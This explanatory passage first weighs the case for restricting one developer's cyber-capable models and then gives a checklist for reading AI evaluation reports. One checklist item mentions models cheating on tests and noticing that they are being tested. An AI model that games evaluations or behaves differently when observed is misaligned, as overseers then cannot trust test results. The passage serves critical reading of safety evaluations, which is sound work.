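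Restricting a model also reduces the risk less if attackers can switch to another. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made this argument in June 2026, when they asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic. In their letter, quoted by the Associated Press, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". AISI's results partly support them, because GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, but the restrictions applied to the later Mythos 5. Any developer could also make the same argument about its rivals' models, so it's a better reason to apply the same rule to all comparable models than to exempt one.

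### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

1. **What does the report claim?** Check whether the claim is about the model, the people who use it or society as a whole. Finding a flaw is a smaller achievement than exploiting it. If the report says that a model has crossed a threshold, find out whether a test showed this or the developer assumed it as a precaution.
2. **What did the evaluators test?** Look for the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, which tools it had, how much computing power it could use and how many attempts it got. Check whether anyone read the records for cheating and for signs that the model had noticed the test. If the developer changed the model afterwards, ask who tested the new version.
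3. **What did they compare it with?** A claim about uplift needs a group without the model. A claim that one model is more dangerous than another needs the same tasks, budget and conditions for both. If there are no confidence intervals, work them out from the number of attempts.
4. **What did they leave out?** Common omissions are human defenders, skilled users, languages other than English and dangers that build up slowly. A good report lists what the evaluators didn't test and says when someone removed information before publication.
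5. **What did someone decide, and by what rule?** Find out who set the threshold, whether they set it before seeing the results, and which safeguards the decision relies on. The report should also say what risk remains, who accepted it and what new evidence would reopen the decision.
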